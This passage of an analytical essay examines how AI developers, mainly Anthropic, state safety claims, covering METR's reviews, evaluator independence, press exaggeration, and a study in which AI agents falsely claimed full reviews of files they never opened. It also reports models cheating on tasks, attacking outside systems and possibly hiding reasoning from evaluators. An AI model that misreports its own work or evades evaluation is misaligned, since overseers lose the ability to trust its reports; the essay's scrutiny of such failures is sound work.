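METR published its own estimate in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

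Because Anthropic had published the threshold, outsiders could use it to challenge the company. But the threshold lies well inside METR's interval, so the evidence doesn't settle who is right. A better commitment would also specify the measurement and what the company will do if the result is inconclusive.

A developer can also weaken such a commitment by changing it. Anthropic updated this threshold between its February and August reports. There may be good reasons for a change, but readers can judge them only if the developer keeps reporting against the old threshold for a while. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to rule out much.

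A developer that makes a clear commitment may have to honour it at a bad time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, that Anthropic abandoned its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance of safety. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### How hedges disappear on the way to a headline

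Publicity can exaggerate a paper's findings even when the paper itself is careful. In 2014, Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the health research they described and with 668 news stories that followed. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the research did, for instance by saying that a food prevents a disease when the study had found only that people who eat it get the disease less often. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't.

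If every release had led to one story, these figures would mean that about seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. The study was observational, so some of the link may exist because certain findings tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Even so, much of the exaggeration was already in text that the universities had approved.

The August 2026 research in which AI agents reduced ten alignment failures in small open models belongs with the other 18%. Anthropic's technical summary concluded that automating research on well-characterised failures "may be practical in the near term", and the company's announcement called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Adrian Bridgwater's article about the research for The New Stack nevertheless ran under the headline "Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures" (Four Signals,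 2026).

The paper's title uses "mitigate" where the headline uses "fixed". The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score. If a model fails 40% of the time and a method closes three-quarters of the gap, the model still fails 10% of the time. The headline also leaves out the small models, so a reader could easily think Claude had repaired itself. "All 10" sounds like a complete list of what can go wrong, but these were just the ten failures the researchers chose to study.

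The headline's second sentence did keep one caveat, that Claude tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. Cheating makes a good story, but that caveat doesn't tell readers how far the result applies. A developer can make the important limit harder to drop by including it in the claim, as in "AI agents reduce ten known failures in small models". A journalist may still cut "in small models", but is much more likely to cut a separate paragraph about limitations.

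Companies also drop their own hedges. In July Anthropic wrote that its models' attacks on outside systems were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but that the distinction wasn't sharp. The company was firmer in a letter to Congress, quoted in Calvin's list, where it put the incidents down to the configuration error and not to bad goals in its models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later walked the letter back and that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better. Having a researcher approve every letter, headline and executive's remark would prevent some of these slips, but it would also slow the company down.

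### When AI agents overstate their own work

Developers increasingly use AI agents to run experiments and search records, so an overclaim can enter a safety report before anyone starts writing it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this might happen by giving twelve models sets of files to review, with tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service. Each model could process all the files at once, and the instructions asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

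Smyth and colleagues then checked the record of each run to see what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

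On these numbers, an agent's assurance that it has read everything is nearly useless. Agents covered all the files in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if every agent that covered all the files said so, only 47% of claims of full coverage would be true.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Telling agents to delegate to other agents increased coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. The study covers only one kind of task, and another AI model judged whether each response was misleading, though the count of unopened files came directly from the records.

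Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's agent-driven July search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, including the fourth incident. In the larger search that followed, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Nothing suggests that an agent falsely claimed to have finished the July search, but a company that relies on an agent's word when it announces "we searched everything" risks repeating a false claim.

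A developer can make its reports more credible with fairly little effort. If it uses an agent to search transcripts, it can check the computer's logs for how many the agent opened and publish that number beside the number it was meant to search. It can also hide known failures among the transcripts to estimate how many the agent misses. If the agent finds 90 of 100 planted failures and four real ones, there are probably four or five real ones in total, assuming the planted failures were no easier to spot.

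### What METR's reviews of Anthropic found

Outside review can catch an overclaim that the developer has missed. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In four of them, it agreed that the risk was low or very low but often disagreed about why.

For the first review, METR read the full report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including the parts hidden from the public, and questioned Anthropic's staff. A draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason towards bad actions without writing the reasoning down, and Anthropic's tests might not reveal this.

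Early in 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic again, this time that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

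A lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone has looked for them. METR's suspicion was justified, since Anthropic had not yet discovered the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

The third review was the most critical of a report's argument. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and repeated this in an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

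In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

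It matters a great deal why a risk is low. In this invented example, two models have the same risk today:

| What keeps the risk low | Chance of dangerous hidden goals | Chance the model is capable enough to act on them | Chance safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if the chance in the third column were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Good alignment | 0.8% | 50% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

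A developer and a reviewer could truthfully agree that the risk is "low" in both cases. But only the second model is evidence of progress on alignment, and the first becomes 25 times as dangerous once its capability catches up. Reports would be much less misleading if they gave each factor separately. Headlines are also likely to leave out the qualifications attached to a statement like "METR agrees that the risk is low."

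The fifth review, from November, is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

### What Anthropic kept out of public view

In 2025 Anthropic withheld a few technical details from the public version of a report, such as how it filters training data and how its models differ. METR compared the public version with the full one and judged the cuts reasonable, because the details would probably have helped competitors and added little to the public's understanding of safety. METR (2026) again received a fuller version of the Opus 4.6 report, with five passages that the public version lacked.

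Anthropic could have vetoed or edited the October 2026 review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. The later cuts to Anthropic's own report were more important. The public version left out examples that made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of that version would have been too optimistic, and could have learned this only from METR. Reviewers can usually say which way the hidden evidence points without revealing it, and it would help if they always did.

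METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. METR was free to disclose the cuts, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

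Most of the best evidence was gone, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement. Before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying. They should be able to check the difficult scientific judgements for themselves, and so find out which evaluators are any good. Cotra also thinks that most companies' claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators would do more good by investigating and publishing new evidence than by certifying those claims. Cotra accepts some cuts, and admits that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack didn't include its prompts or code.

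### Is METR independent?

The value of METR's agreement also depends on whether it is free to disagree. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It also recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

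Gyges's other objections don't depend on anyone's motives. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Even a scrupulous evaluator might soften a report to keep its access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation published by the AI Evaluator Forum, can't deal with this pressure, and that its employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated and pending job offers from it.

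Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some cuts to what they publish.

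METR's defenders can argue from its record that a captured evaluator would be unlikely to call its host's main safety argument "far from adequate", or to tell the public that the host had removed most of the best evidence. A sceptic can answer that METR criticised the arguments but almost always accepted the conclusion, and that customers and politicians remember the conclusion.

The agreements alone can't show whether METR is a strict reviewer or a friendly one, because the risk may really have been low. Suppose a strict reviewer would agree with a correct rating nine times in ten, and a friendly one would always agree. Four agreements would then be only about 1.5 times as likely from the friendly reviewer as from the strict one. METR's response to a rating it thought was wrong would be a much better test.

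Gyges suggests that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers. An auditor guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever it published, would feel much less pressure to be agreeable. But the company could end up with a hostile or incompetent auditor it couldn't remove, which is presumably why companies don't volunteer for such contracts.

### Does careful wording hide good news?

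An optimist might object that this caution would make real progress sound like failure. If researchers are faulted only for being too hopeful, they will learn to sound gloomy, and the public will be just as misinformed. Bowman made much the same complaint about underclaiming, and the theory of reputation partly supports it, since an honest speaker may slant a report to avoid looking biased.

Scoring forecasts answers part of this objection because excessive pessimism worsens a score, as excessive optimism does. When seven of ten claims hold, a speaker who gave each a 45% chance gets the same score as one who said 95% (0.27, where lower is better). Optimists who are right have the most to gain. If nine of ten hopeful claims come true, someone who said 90% each time scores 0.09, while a pessimist who said 40% scores 0.34. Researchers who think alignment is going well could use such a record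 to show it, without having to persuade people that they are unbiased.

Precise good news can also be more persuasive than vague good news. "Deception fell from 4% to 1% on tests the method's designers had never seen" is a better advertisement for a method than "our most aligned model yet", at least to potential funders. A blanket hedge such as "our results may not generalise" protects the speaker but doesn't help the reader, because it is true of nearly all research. A specific caveat such as "we tested no runs longer than an hour" is much more useful because it shows the reader where the next problem might be.

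Some evidence suggests that careful wording doesn't reduce publicity. Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. In a 2019 randomised trial by some of the same researchers, about 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had asked for headlines and claims that matched the evidence. Health research from universities is an easier case than AI, though, because a university isn't trying to sell the study.

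An AI developer that writes "below 0.3% in conditions like these" may lose a customer to a rival that writes "safe". The guessing-game experiments suggest that the rival's claim will usually go unchallenged, because people rarely check confident claims. Individual developers therefore have limited incentive to be careful, and a shared reporting format would help more than good intentions. If every system card had to give the number of tests, the conditions, the failures and a probability estimate for someone to score later, omissions would at least be easy to notice.
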